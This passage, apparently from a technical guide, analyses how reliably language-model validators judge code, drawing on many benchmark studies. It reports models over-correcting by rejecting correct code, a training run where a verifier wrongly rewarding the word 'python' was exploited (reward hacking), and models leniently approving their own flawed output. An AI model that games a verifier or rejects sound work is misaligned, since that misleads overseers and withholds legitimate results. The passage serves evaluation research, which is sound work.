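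Hegazy and colleagues propose a stopping rule based on labelled records of past runs. It turns the verifier's recent scores into a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when a proposal is wrong, and it divides an overall error budget among the rounds. With a budget of 10% split evenly over five rounds, the first accepted proposal needs evidence of at least 1 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50. A single pass from the example validator could count for at most 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, which is far too little. They tested the method on simulated data and protein design, and a code pipeline would need its own labelled runs.

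The right assumption therefore depends on what the pipeline does after a failure:

| Next step after a failure | What to assume about the next check |
|---|---|
| Run the same tests on the same code | The result will repeat, unless the tests or their environment are unstable. |
| Send the same artifact to the same model | Most errors will repeat, but some verdicts will change. |
| Send the same artifact to another model | Some errors will repeat, because models share blind spots. |
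| Generate a new artifact without feedback | There is a new chance of a false approval, and the generator may repeat its mistake. |
| Revise the artifact using the validator's reason | Error rates from single checks may no longer apply. |

### Measuring the two error rates

Measuring a and b requires artifacts known to be sound and artifacts known to be flawed. Each rate is measured on only one of these groups, so the test set doesn't need the same mix of sound and flawed artifacts as the pipeline. The formula also requires p, which has to come from the pipeline.

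Pairing sound and flawed versions of the same code is a good start. For the refund example, a developer could take three components that all use cents and make a flawed copy by changing "cents" to "dollars" in the description. If the validator fails both versions, it probably hasn't detected the fault and is objecting to something else. Pairs also keep the task's difficulty constant, unlike separate collections of sound and flawed code.

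Seeded faults like this take little work because the developer already knows the right verdict. But someone still has to confirm that the original was sound and that the change creates a fault, since changing code that never runs doesn't. Seeded faults can also be easier to catch than real ones, as GPT-4-turbo's results in the experiments by Crupi and colleagues suggest. Seeding faults that the generator has made before, such as wrong units, is more realistic.

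Items from the pipeline itself are the most relevant, but somebody has to label them. The evidence for a "flawed" label can be stronger than the evidence for a "sound" one. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a model judging a program must also supply an input that makes the program fail, if it can find one. A valid input that does this proves a flaw even if the official tests missed it, but failing to find one doesn't prove the program is sound. Some items labelled "sound" will therefore have undiscovered faults, and a validator that correctly rejects them will seem wrong.

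#### Sampling from the validator's own verdicts

Reviewers need to label artifacts that failed as well as those that passed. Checking only the passed ones shows how reliable a pass is, but not how many flawed artifacts the validator caught. If reviewers label equal numbers of each, the results need weighting.

Shi and colleagues' study of tool descriptions shows how large the difference can be. They labelled 200 tools that their checker had flagged and 200 that it hadn't. Of these, 192 of the flagged tools and 5 of the unflagged tools had a mismatch. In the sample, the checker missed 5 of 197 mismatches, which looks like a false approval rate of 2.5%.

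But the checker had flagged only 1,907 of the 19,200 tools. If the labelled tools are typical of their groups, about 1,830 flagged tools had real mismatches, and so did 2.5% of the 17,293 unflagged tools, or about 430. The checker would then have missed about 430 of 2,260 mismatches, a false approval rate of about 19%. This estimate rests on five missed mismatches, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 35%, which is still well above 2.5%.

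#### Correcting the pass rate

Once a and b are known, a developer can estimate p without labelling more artifacts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that was first published in 1978. If r is the share of artifacts that pass, then:

p = (r − b) / (a − b)

If the example validator passes 45% of artifacts, an estimated (0.45 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 30% are sound. Reporting the raw 45% would overstate the generator's quality. The correction fails when a equals b, because the validator then passes sound and flawed artifacts equally often. For example, a validator that passes everything has a 100% pass rate regardless of how many artifacts are sound.

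The accuracy of the estimate depends on the labels used to measure a and b. In one example from Lee and colleagues, it takes about 200 labelled items, half correct and half incorrect, to narrow the 95% confidence interval for p to less than 10 percentage points. They suggest starting by labelling about ten items of each kind, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

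#### Measuring again when the generator changes

The false approval rate depends on both the validator and the generator whose work it checks. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests passed only 1.5% of wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models presumably make subtler mistakes, which a fixed set of tests is more likely to miss.

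This is compatible with the results of Stroebl and colleagues, who found more false positives with weaker models. They measured the share of passed solutions that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong solutions that pass. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct solution. With these two false approval rates, a passing solution would have an 88% chance of being correct if it came from the weak model and 97% if it came from the strong one.

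*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) offers more direct evidence that a validator may not transfer from one model's outputs to another's. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had models write small Python checkers and refine them on labelled outputs from GPT-4.1, then applied the checkers to outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They measured F1, which falls with both false approvals and false rejections. On a function-calling benchmark, the checkers written by GPT-5.4 fell from 85 to 50. On an instruction-following benchmark, those written by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 82 to 80. Some of the decline may be due to overfitting, since the checkers had been refined on the GPT-4.1 outputs.

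A developer should measure the validator again, at least on a small sample, after changing the generator. A fixed test set written by others can also overstate how well a model will check its own work.

### What zero false approvals proves

A validator that approves no flawed items in a test may still approve some in use. If it approves a fraction b of flawed items in the long run, it will reject all n flawed items in a test with probability (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for b gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends this "rule of three" for samples larger than 30 and warns that investigators must also ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. Anyone testing a validator must similarly ask what kinds of faults the test included.

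Clover, which checks code, descriptions and formal annotations against one another, accepted none of 240 faulty programs. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/240, or 1.25%, on its false approval rate. Sun and colleagues made those 240 programs by altering 60 originals in four ways each. If Clover tends to handle all four versions of a program alike, the sample is closer to 60 independent items and the limit is closer to 5%. The limit is also 5% for each kind of alteration taken separately, because each was tested on only 60 programs.

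Only six of the faulty programs that Clover rejected had faults that Sun and colleagues hadn't seeded. The rule of three is too rough for such a small sample, but an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 39% for the false approval rate. If 30% of a pipeline's programs are sound and Clover passes 87% of them, 88% of the passed programs would be sound at a false approval rate of 5%, but only 49% would be at 39%. Clover's rate is probably much lower than 39%, but six programs are too few to confirm that.

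The same arithmetic gives the number of flawed items a test needs. Showing that the false approval rate is below 5% takes at least 60 flawed items with no approvals, and showing that it is below 1% takes 300. If a pipeline's output is 90% sound, labelling 600 random artifacts would yield only about 60 flawed ones. Seeded faults can supply more, but their results should be reported separately.

The range is also wide when a validator approves some of the flawed items in a test. If it approves 12 of 40, its measured rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%. With a = 0.8 and p = 0.3, the share of passed artifacts that are sound would be 66% at the low end of that interval and 43% at the high end.

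### Typical error rates

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors by the verifiers that reward models during training. The table shows some of the rates from the review. The last column applies the formula with p = 0.3.

| Verifier | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Accepted items that are sound (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 52% |
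| Fixed rules, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 100% |
| Weak model judging medical answers against a rubric | 10.3% | 6.8% | 80% |
| Weak model judging science answers against a rubric | 19.8% | 4.4% | 67% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores maths answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 93% |

The example validator, with rates of 30% and 20%, is thus close to a real one. However, none of these verifiers checked code, so the table is a guide to plausible rates but does not replace measurement. The two rubric judges were compared against the verdicts of a panel of stronger models, which can also be wrong. AceMath-7B-RM's low false approval rate was measured on artificially corrupted answers, a form of seeded fault.

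Language models more often err by approving too much, but AceMath-7B-RM is an exception. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the error depends on what a verifier checks and who built it. In one code study they review, 62% of the tests that language models wrote to repair a weak test suite were defective and rejected the reference solution. Replacing a lenient judge with generated tests may therefore exchange false approvals for false rejections.

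They also found that when a model trains against the verifier, the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a model can learn to exploit predictable ones. In one experiment, a verifier that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" drove accuracy from 86% to below 1%. The effect should be weaker in a pipeline that only regenerates code, because it doesn't train the generator, but developers who tune prompts to raise the pass rate could produce a similar effect by hand.

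An average error rate can hide large differences between easy and hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that wrongly rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Its false approval rate also rose from 32% to 83% as the generator got stronger.

### Why accuracy and agreement can mislead

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, so it depends on the mix of sound and flawed test items. If 90% of the items are sound, a validator that passes everything is 90% accurate but useless, because it catches no flaws. The example validator catches 70% of the flaws but is only 79% accurate on the same items.

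The mix of errors has the same weakness. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60–65% of the errors by its three best small judges were approvals of wrong answers. This suggests leniency, but the percentage would change with the share of wrong answers in the test, even if the judges' rates of approving wrong answers and rejecting correct ones stayed the same.

A better single number is J, which equals a − b, or 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Whatever the mix of items, J is 0 for a validator that passes everything, 0.5 for the example validator and 1 for a perfect one. But J weights the two kinds of error equally. A stricter validator with a = 0.6 and b = 0.1 also has a J of 0.5, yet with p = 0.3 its passes are right 72% of the time, compared with 53% for the example validator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting J and both rates, each with a confidence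 interval.

Agreement between validators has similar problems. Two validators that each pass 90% of items at random will agree 82% of the time without examining anything. Agreement with people is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the items are sound. ToolLoop's validator matched human annotators on 94% of 100 samples, but if 90 of those samples were sound, a validator that passed everything would have scored 90%.

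Models also tend to be wrong about the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges gave about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on items where another kind of model had been confidently wrong. They gave the same wrong answer in 96% of those verdicts, compared with the 50% expected from how they judged other items.

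A validator can give the same verdict on every run and still be wrong. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, therefore separates cases where every run is right from cases where every run makes the same error. Making this distinction requires labelled items.

Disagreement is more useful because it helps to choose which items people should label. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, most of the answers on which verifiers disagreed were incorrect. But labelling only those would miss the flaws that every validator overlooks, so people should also label some items that passed unanimously.

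## Rejecting correct code, and the effect of asking for a fix

To get corrected code, a pipeline has to ask the model for it, and asking can change the verdict. In experiments with models from 2024 and 2025, some validators rejected far more correct code when asked for an explanation and a fix. Researchers use the term over-correction for cases where a model finds faults in correct work and changes it.

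### Three prompts for the same programs

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, took more than 700 short Python tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a small set of classic algorithms with known defects. They paired a correct program with a buggy one for each task. Five models judged the programs one at a time, seeing the task description but no tests. Each model worked with three prompts:

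1. The first asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no.
2. The second asked for the same verdict, then a short explanation of why the code did or didn't meet the requirement.
3. The third asked for the verdict and then, if the answer was no, a specific explanation and corrected code.

The table shows the HumanEval results. Each cell gives the false approval rate, then the false rejection rate.

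| Model | Verdict | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% / 26.2% | 0% / 58.5% | 0% / 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% / 26.2% | 1.2% / 34.1% | 0.6% / 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% / 25.6% | 7.3% / 23.2% | 5.5% / 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% / 35.9% | 14.6% / 31.1% | 4.9% / 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% / 57.3% | 6.7% / 86.6% | 6.1% / 84.1% |

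GPT-4o changed the most. Across the 164 HumanEval tasks, the third prompt prevented 4 false approvals and added 77 false rejections. On MBPP, it eliminated nearly all 19 false approvals but raised false rejections from 184 to 451.

Even the gain in safety is uncertain. If 30% of a pipeline's programs are correct, 93% of the programs GPT-4o passes with the first prompt would be correct. With the third prompt, all of them would be correct at the measured rates, but zero approvals among 164 buggy programs is compatible with a true approval rate of about 1.8% for such programs. At that rate, only 86% of the passed programs would be correct, because GPT-4o passes so few correct programs with this prompt that even a few buggy ones make up a large share.

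Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted much less, but it already rejected 58.5% of correct MBPP programs with the shortest prompt, and 62.3% with the longest. Asking Mistral for an explanation made it more lenient, lowering its false rejection rate and more than doubling its false approval rate on HumanEval. Also asking for a fix made it stricter than it was with the shortest prompt.

Going from the second prompt to the third had a more consistent effect than going from the first to the second. It raised the false rejection rate on all three benchmarks for every model except Llama, whose rate fell on all three.

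Some of these differences may be noise. Jin and Chen report the third prompt's rates twice, the second time as a baseline for a filter they tested, and the two sets don't match. On HumanEval, Claude's false rejection rate is 36.0% in the first set and 46.0% in the second, and Gemini's is 34.1% and 25.0%. Jin and Chen mention that hosted models can vary slightly between runs, but a difference of ten percentage points is larger than that. With the second set, Gemini's increase on HumanEval nearly disappears and its rates on the other two benchmarks fall. The increases for GPT-4o, Claude and Mistral remain.

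An earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), tested three models on correct programs only and found the same trend, but with different rejection rates. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval rose from 48% to 78% to 89% across the three prompts, starting more than 20 points higher than in the 2026 paper. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose only from 41% to 47%. On MBPP, asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet for an explanation reduced its false rejections from 43% to 34%. The prompt does increase false rejections for some models, but the size of the effect has to be measured for the model and prompt in use.

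### The request acts before the fix exists

All three prompts ask for the yes or no first, so a model that follows the instructions gives its verdict before writing any explanation or code. Merely asking for the explanation or code must therefore have caused the extra rejections.

Jin and Chen suggest that the longer prompts encourage deeper auditing. That is hard to reconcile with the order of the steps, because the model must give its verdict before writing any analysis. A simpler explanation is that asking for a fix implies the code needs one. The third prompt also asks for its second and third steps only after a "no", whereas the second prompt asks for an explanation after either verdict. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of requesting a fix from the effect of making the later steps depend on a rejection.

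This is another reason to request the fix in a separate call after a fail verdict, so that the first call doesn't need to mention fixing. Jin and Chen didn't test such a pipeline, but their shortest prompt is effectively its first call, and GPT-4o made far fewer false rejections with that prompt.

The results also don't show that reasoning makes a validator worse, since the explanations came too late to affect the verdicts. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested the effect of order directly by asking models whether a module in Verilog, a language for describing hardware, met its specification. For three models that normally gave short answers, Mahmud separately varied whether the reason came before or after the verdict and whether the prompt told the model to trace the logic step by step.

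Putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 points on average, even without the tracing instruction. Adding that instruction while leaving the verdict first tripled the length of the output and lowered accuracy by about a point. Making both changes raised accuracy the most, by 11 to 16 points. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, and most of the improvement came from fewer false rejections.

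Other tasks don't show this pattern. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two small models judged medical and scientific answers against written criteria. Giving the verdict before the critique was the most accurate option in five of eight settings. It produced more positive verdicts than writing the critique first, which meant fewer false rejections but more false approvals. In the fact-checking experiments in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), the order changed the accuracy of three 8-billion-parameter models by less than 3 points. Reasoning first probably matters more when a model can't recognise the answer quickly and has to work out what code does, as in the hardware task or when checking a refund function that calls several others.

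### The reasons models give

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections by their main complaint:

| Complaint about correct code | Share |
|---|---|
| The algorithm is wrong or skips a step | 48.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that the description doesn't contain | 14.1% |
| The code mishandles a boundary, such as using < where it needs ≤ | 13.2% |
| The code conflicts with the description, which the model has misread | 11.7% |
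| Everything else, including speed, style and rounding | 12.8% |

Complaints about style and speed were rare, so telling a validator to ignore style, as the refund prompt does, would prevent few of these errors. The largest category, "the algorithm is wrong", explains little because it mostly restates the verdict. Jin and Chen note that these claims often came without a checkable example.

The model could be required to quote the clause it says the code violates and to give an input with the resulting wrong output. For the refund function, it could report that `refund(order, 42)` records 42 when the test expects 4200. A program can then run that call to check the claim. Jin and Chen didn't test this requirement, but it would make many vague rejections easy to dismiss.

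Mahmud found similar reasons in hardware reviews. Models misapplied the rules of Verilog, invented requirements about timing or reset style, and rejected legal code written in a newer dialect of the language.

#### Explanations that contradict the verdict

Jin and Chen also had GPT-4o check whether each explanation supported its verdict. GPT-4o's own reviews contained 61 contradictions, and in 93% of them the verdict was "no" but the explanation described the code as correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash's reviews contained 147, and in 88% of them the model approved the program and then described a defect in it. Most contradictions from Llama and Mistral were also approvals followed by criticism.

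Contradictions between verdict and explanation are too rare to account for over-correction. GPT-4o wrongly rejected correct programs more than 1,000 times across the two prompts that asked for explanations, but fewer than 60 of its rejections came with an explanation that supported the code. In nearly all the other cases, the explanation supported the wrong verdict.

Contradictions between a model's verdict and its reasoning are still a useful warning. A model that gives its verdict first may then work through the code and reach the opposite conclusion. Mahmud recorded 15 such replies. In one, Gemma 4 passed a module and then wrote that it computed XOR, although the specification asked for XNOR. When the models gave their reasoning first, they got all 15 right. A pipeline that finds a contradiction should treat the result as unresolved, because either the verdict or the reasoning may be wrong.

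Asking for a fix had mixed effects on consistency. On MBPP, the number of contradictory or unclear explanations rose from 60 to 89 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fell from 141 to 97 for Gemini.

#### Naming a symptom without its cause

When a model correctly rejected a buggy program, Jin and Chen compared its explanation with the known fault. Depending on the model and benchmark, 91% to 100% of explanations matched the symptom, such as a wrong output or a crash. Only 38% to 75% matched the type of bug.

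Part of this gap comes from the labels. "Incorrect output" describes most bugs, so it is easy to match, but the bug types overlap, which makes them harder to match. In one example, a function that counts digits stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model's explanation identified that condition and gave the right value, but classified the fault as missing logic. The dataset's label was "value misuse", so the explanation counted as a mismatch, even though a developer could have used it to fix the bug.

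In Mahmud's audit, 94% of correct detections came with an explanation that identified the actual defect. The exceptions came mostly from models that reject a lot of code. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41%. In another case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rejected a module with a faulty reset, but they cited a legal piece of syntax as the error and never mentioned the reset. A fix based on that explanation would leave the reset faulty.

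### Comparing behaviour before judging

In their 2025 experiment, Jin and Chen tried two other prompts that don't ask for a fix. The two-phase prompt has the model list everything the code must do to meet the requirement, then mark each item as satisfied or not before giving a verdict. The behavioral-comparison prompt has it summarise what the program should do, describe what the code does, and compare the two point by point.

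GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 48% with the verdict-only prompt to 28% with the two-phase prompt and 15% with the behavioral comparison. Each of the latter two prompts lowered the rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, but the two-phase prompt raised GPT-4o's rate on MBPP from 36% to 52%.

These figures come only from correct programs, so a prompt that made the model approve everything would have scored perfectly. Jin and Chen added buggy programs in 2026 but didn't repeat these two prompts, so it is unclear whether the prompts also make the model approve more buggy code. The prompts are still worth testing for consistency checks. For the refund components, a behavioral comparison would put "takes dollars" next to "adds cents" before the model gave its verdict.

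### The Fix-guided Verification Filter

Jin and Chen's remedy in 2026 treats the proposed fix as something to test. Their Fix-guided Verification Filter applies when a model rejects a program and supplies a corrected version. It runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. There are four cases:

| Original program | Proposed fix | Likely meaning | What the filter does |
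|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs on the extra inputs | The fix was unnecessary | Changes the verdict to a pass |
| Fails | Fails | The extra tests demand too much, or the fix is wrong | Uses only the benchmark's tests and asks the model again, up to twice. If that settles nothing, the fail stands. |
| Passes | Fails | The fix broke working code | Changes the verdict to a pass |
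| Fails | Passes | The fix repaired a real fault | Keeps the fail |

Averaged over the five models, the filter cut the false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False approvals rose slightly in most settings. GPT-4o's rate rose from zero to 1.8% on HumanEval (3 programs), while Gemini's fell from 7.8% to 6.4%. A filter that only turns fails into passes cannot reduce approvals, so the figures before and after presumably come from different runs.

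The filter's main limitation is that it uses the benchmark's own tests. The correct programs are the benchmark's own solutions, so running those tests on the original programs alone should approve nearly all of them without any model. The filter still rejected 16% of them on HumanEval. Its results therefore mostly show that good tests can correct a wrong verdict, and a deployed validator usually doesn't have such tests.

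Without the benchmark's tests, only generated tests remain, and these can also reject correct code. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, had models write test suites from function descriptions, then ran the suites on programs already sorted into correct and incorrect by a much more thorough set of tests. Suites from four Qwen2.5 models, which date from 2024, accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct HumanEval programs. In a separate run with the 14-billion-parameter model, 70% of the suites ran properly but contained wrong expected outputs. Reasoning before writing the tests helped a newer Claude Opus model but not GPT-5.1.

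Discarding every suite that rejected a known correct program reduced false rejections to about 5% or less. But this removed between 61% and 95% of the suites, and a pipeline generating new code may have no correct program to check them against.

Part of the filter could work without the benchmark's tests. Chen and colleagues found that models choose good test inputs even when they get the expected outputs wrong. When they used a reference program to correct the wrong outputs in one model's test suites, the suites caught about 95% of incorrect programs. Comparing an original program with its proposed fix requires inputs but no expected outputs, so a deployed validator could at least check whether the fix changes the program's behavior.

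That comparison can't justify a pass, though. If a validator correctly rejects the refund function but its "fix" changes only the comment, both versions behave the same, and the faulty function would pass under the first rule in the table unless an independent test caught it. Matching outputs show that either the original code was correct or the fix failed to repair it, so the pipeline needs another check to determine which.

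### When the description is at fault

Some of these rejections may be reasonable. When a description is vague, a correct program can follow one reading while the model judges it by another, and Jin and Chen acknowledge that this could inflate their false rejection rates.

There is good evidence that vague descriptions are common in coding benchmarks. *MHPP* (2024) attributes 10.6% of the errors it examined on MBPP to unclear problem descriptions and another 8.2% to missing constraints or incorrect tests. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), an automated review flagged 552 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench as having two or more reasonable readings, though such a review may flag too many.

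Newer benchmarks have the problem too. The audit in *TestJack* (2026) found underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a task whose instructions told agents to fall back on a directory's name. Two agents did so and reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample`.

Vague descriptions may explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected many more correct programs on MBPP, whose descriptions are very short, than on HumanEval. Vagueness alone can't explain why GPT-4o's rejection rate for correct programs nearly tripled between prompts, since the programs and descriptions stayed the same. A request for a fix could make a model more likely to object to gaps in a description.

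Mahmud's hardware benchmark is a better test because it leaves out tasks whose specifications are incomplete or contradict the reference solution. It contains 114 specifications, each with one correct module and one buggy module.

| Model | False approval rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% |
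| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |

Mahmud tested 12 models, and only one module led all of them to the wrong verdict. Its specification did turn out to conflict with the reference. On every other module, at least one model reached the right verdict from the same text, so most of the rejections by GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 were probably mistakes. The results also show that over-correction isn't inevitable in newer models. The best figures may somewhat overstate the models' ability, because most of the designs come from a public benchmark and the models may have seen the correct solutions in training.

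A vague description is still worth reporting. If the refund tool's description gave no unit, a validator would be right to object, but the right fix would be to add the unit to the description, not to change the function.

### Current models writing their own checks

A model can write a program to give the verdict instead of giving it directly. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 models do this on 222 tasks, including 47 repairs to real software repositories. For each task, an agent received the same instructions and environment as someone solving it, and wrote a program to pass valid solutions and fail invalid ones. Yin and colleagues then ran the program on hidden solutions, including different valid solutions to the same task.

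| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Valid repairs accepted | Invalid repairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 95% | 78% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68% | 86% | 63% | 96% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 83% | 80% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 96% | 55% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52% | 83% | 13% | 79% |

All 19 models accepted valid solutions less reliably than they rejected invalid ones. For every model, most of the valid solutions it didn't accept received an explicit fail, though in some cases the checking program crashed or timed out instead. So recent models still reject many valid solutions when they write executable checks, while the best models in Mahmud's experiment rarely rejected valid code when they read short modules. The tasks are too different to show how much of that contrast comes from writing a check instead of judging the code directly.

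In records for nine of the models, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from checkers that failed every solution to their task, valid or not. Even the top-ranked model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote between 68 and 75 such checkers for the 222 tasks in each of four separate sets of runs. Generating another solution would be pointless with such a checker, so a pipeline can track how often each checker passes a solution and examine any that pass none.

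#### Confirmatory self-testing

The agents could test their checkers before submitting them, and many did. Yin and colleagues read the code and records of 16 faulty checkers written by GPT-6 Astra to find out why testing hadn't helped.

In one case, the task was to repair a bug in Django. The agent wrote a checker that rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`, apparently to stop solutions from tampering with the tests. But Django also keeps ordinary source code in files with that name. In the agent's own tests, the checker worked as intended, accepting a correct repair to `query.py` and rejecting an incorrect repair and an empty one. But all four valid solutions in the hidden set changed an `__init__.py` file, so the checker rejected them all.

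Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing. The agent's tests confirm that the checker accepts the solution the agent had in mind, but they don't test whether the checker's unnecessary conditions reject other correct solutions. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would more invalid solutions, because an unnecessary condition can reject those too. This could happen with the refund function if a checker searched the code for `amount * 100`. The agent's solution would contain that expression and pass, while a correct function that called a helper named `to_cents` would fail.

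Eight of the 16 checkers had this problem. The agent submitted the other eight without ever getting a valid solution to pass. One of these had to count the office items in an order using a list of keywords. The list left out "headphones", so the checker found two items instead of three and rejected all nine valid solutions. Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain failures, so the cases don't show how common each cause is.

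More reasoning effort made little difference to GPT-6 Astra's overall scores, but it made the agent use up its allowance of test runs far more often. In one setup, this happened on 77 of 127 tasks, up from 4. The agent can then have no runs left to test the finished checker.

Yin and colleagues recommend reserving some runs for that final test and including valid solutions that differ from the agent's own. They haven't measured how much this helps, but the Django case suggests that it needn't make a checker accept invalid repairs. Three other checkers that GPT-6 Astra wrote for the same task accepted all four valid repairs and rejected all ten invalid ones.

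## Approving flawed code when the checker is also the author

The model that wrote a piece of code is the easiest one to ask for a check. It is already connected to the pipeline, and one more call costs little. There is also an argument that self-checking should work, which rests on three premises:

1. Checking an artifact is easier than producing it.
2. The check uses information that production missed.
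3. Production and checking fail on different items.

The argument depends most on premise 3, because even an easy, well-informed check won't help if the checker makes the same mistakes as the author. Suppose a model approves only 10% of a standard set of flawed functions. If that 10% consists of functions with unit mistakes, and the model also tends to make unit mistakes when it writes code, it will approve most of its own flawed functions.

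### Is checking easier than producing?

How much checking helps depends on the task. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, none about code. Checking helped more on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school maths than on questions of fact. Solving a large Sudoku can take an enormous search, but checking a finished grid only means looking at each row, column and box. With a question of fact, recognising a wrong answer takes the same knowledge as giving the right one.

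Checking code can require both reading it and knowing facts outside it. A model can easily see that a function multiplies by 100, but to judge whether that is correct, it has to know that the shop's payment provider expects cents. A model that was wrong about this while writing the code will probably be wrong about it while checking.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all 2025 models, wrote the solutions and then judged their own steps. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of its steps accurately than it had written correctly.

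This is a lower bar than it seems, because a model that marked every step as correct would be right about exactly the steps it had got right, and its two scores would be equal. To score higher as a checker, it only has to reject more flawed steps than sound ones. Weaker checkers in the benchmark came close to marking everything correct. Across solutions from all three authors, the published scores imply that Claude Sonnet 4 approved about 56% of flawed steps and GPT-4.1 about 86%, while each rejected less than 3% of sound ones. Models that were better at solving such problems were generally better at checking them, so checking may be easier than solving but still too hard for a model that can't solve the problem.

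### Does the check use anything new?

Models sometimes write faults that they can detect on review. *Broken by Default* (2026) describes 89 pieces of generated code that Z3, an automated theorem prover, had proved to contain a security vulnerability. When the researchers asked each model to review its own code, the models flagged 70 of the 89 and wrongly approved the other 19 (21%).

The review prompt helped because it specified the kind of fault to look for. A prompt to check only whether the components agree lacks that hint. All 89 samples were also vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would have scored perfectly.

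Having the right information doesn't guarantee the right verdict either. Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, had 11 models translate short functions from Python 2 to Python 3. Some contained traps, such as `5/2`, which gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3, so a translation that keeps the same expression changes the result. In a separate call, each model then judged whether the old function and its own translation behaved the same way, without being told who had written the translation.

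On the functions with traps of this kind, the models approved 83 of the 262 translations that had changed the behaviour, or 32%. That average describes few of the models well. Six of the 11 approved none of their faulty translations, while one approved all 25 of its own, and three models accounted for 70 of the 83 false approvals. (Rejecting everything would also give a score of zero.)

In one of the false approvals, the model correctly explained that division works differently in the two versions of Python. It then concluded that the behaviour was unchanged because the translation used the same division operator, although the difference it had just explained should have led it to reject the code.

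A separate check may also add little when a model has already checked its work while writing. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". These phrases appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Lu and colleagues suggest this is why Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing from checking themselves again.

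### Four explanations for approving one's own flawed code

A high false approval rate on a model's own code has at least four possible explanations, which call for different remedies, so the rate alone doesn't show that the model favours itself.

| Explanation | What it means | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| General leniency | The model approves too much flawed code, whoever wrote it. | Give it flawed code by other authors. |
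| Own-error dependence | The model approves its own flawed code more often than comparable flawed code by others. | Have several models judge one another's errors, and allow for how hard each author's errors are to spot. |
| Preference for its own style | The model favours code that looks like its own, whether or not it works. | Remove comments and rename variables without changing what the code does. |
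| Self-attribution bias | The model rates the same code more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own output. | Keep the code fixed and change only where it appears in the conversation. |

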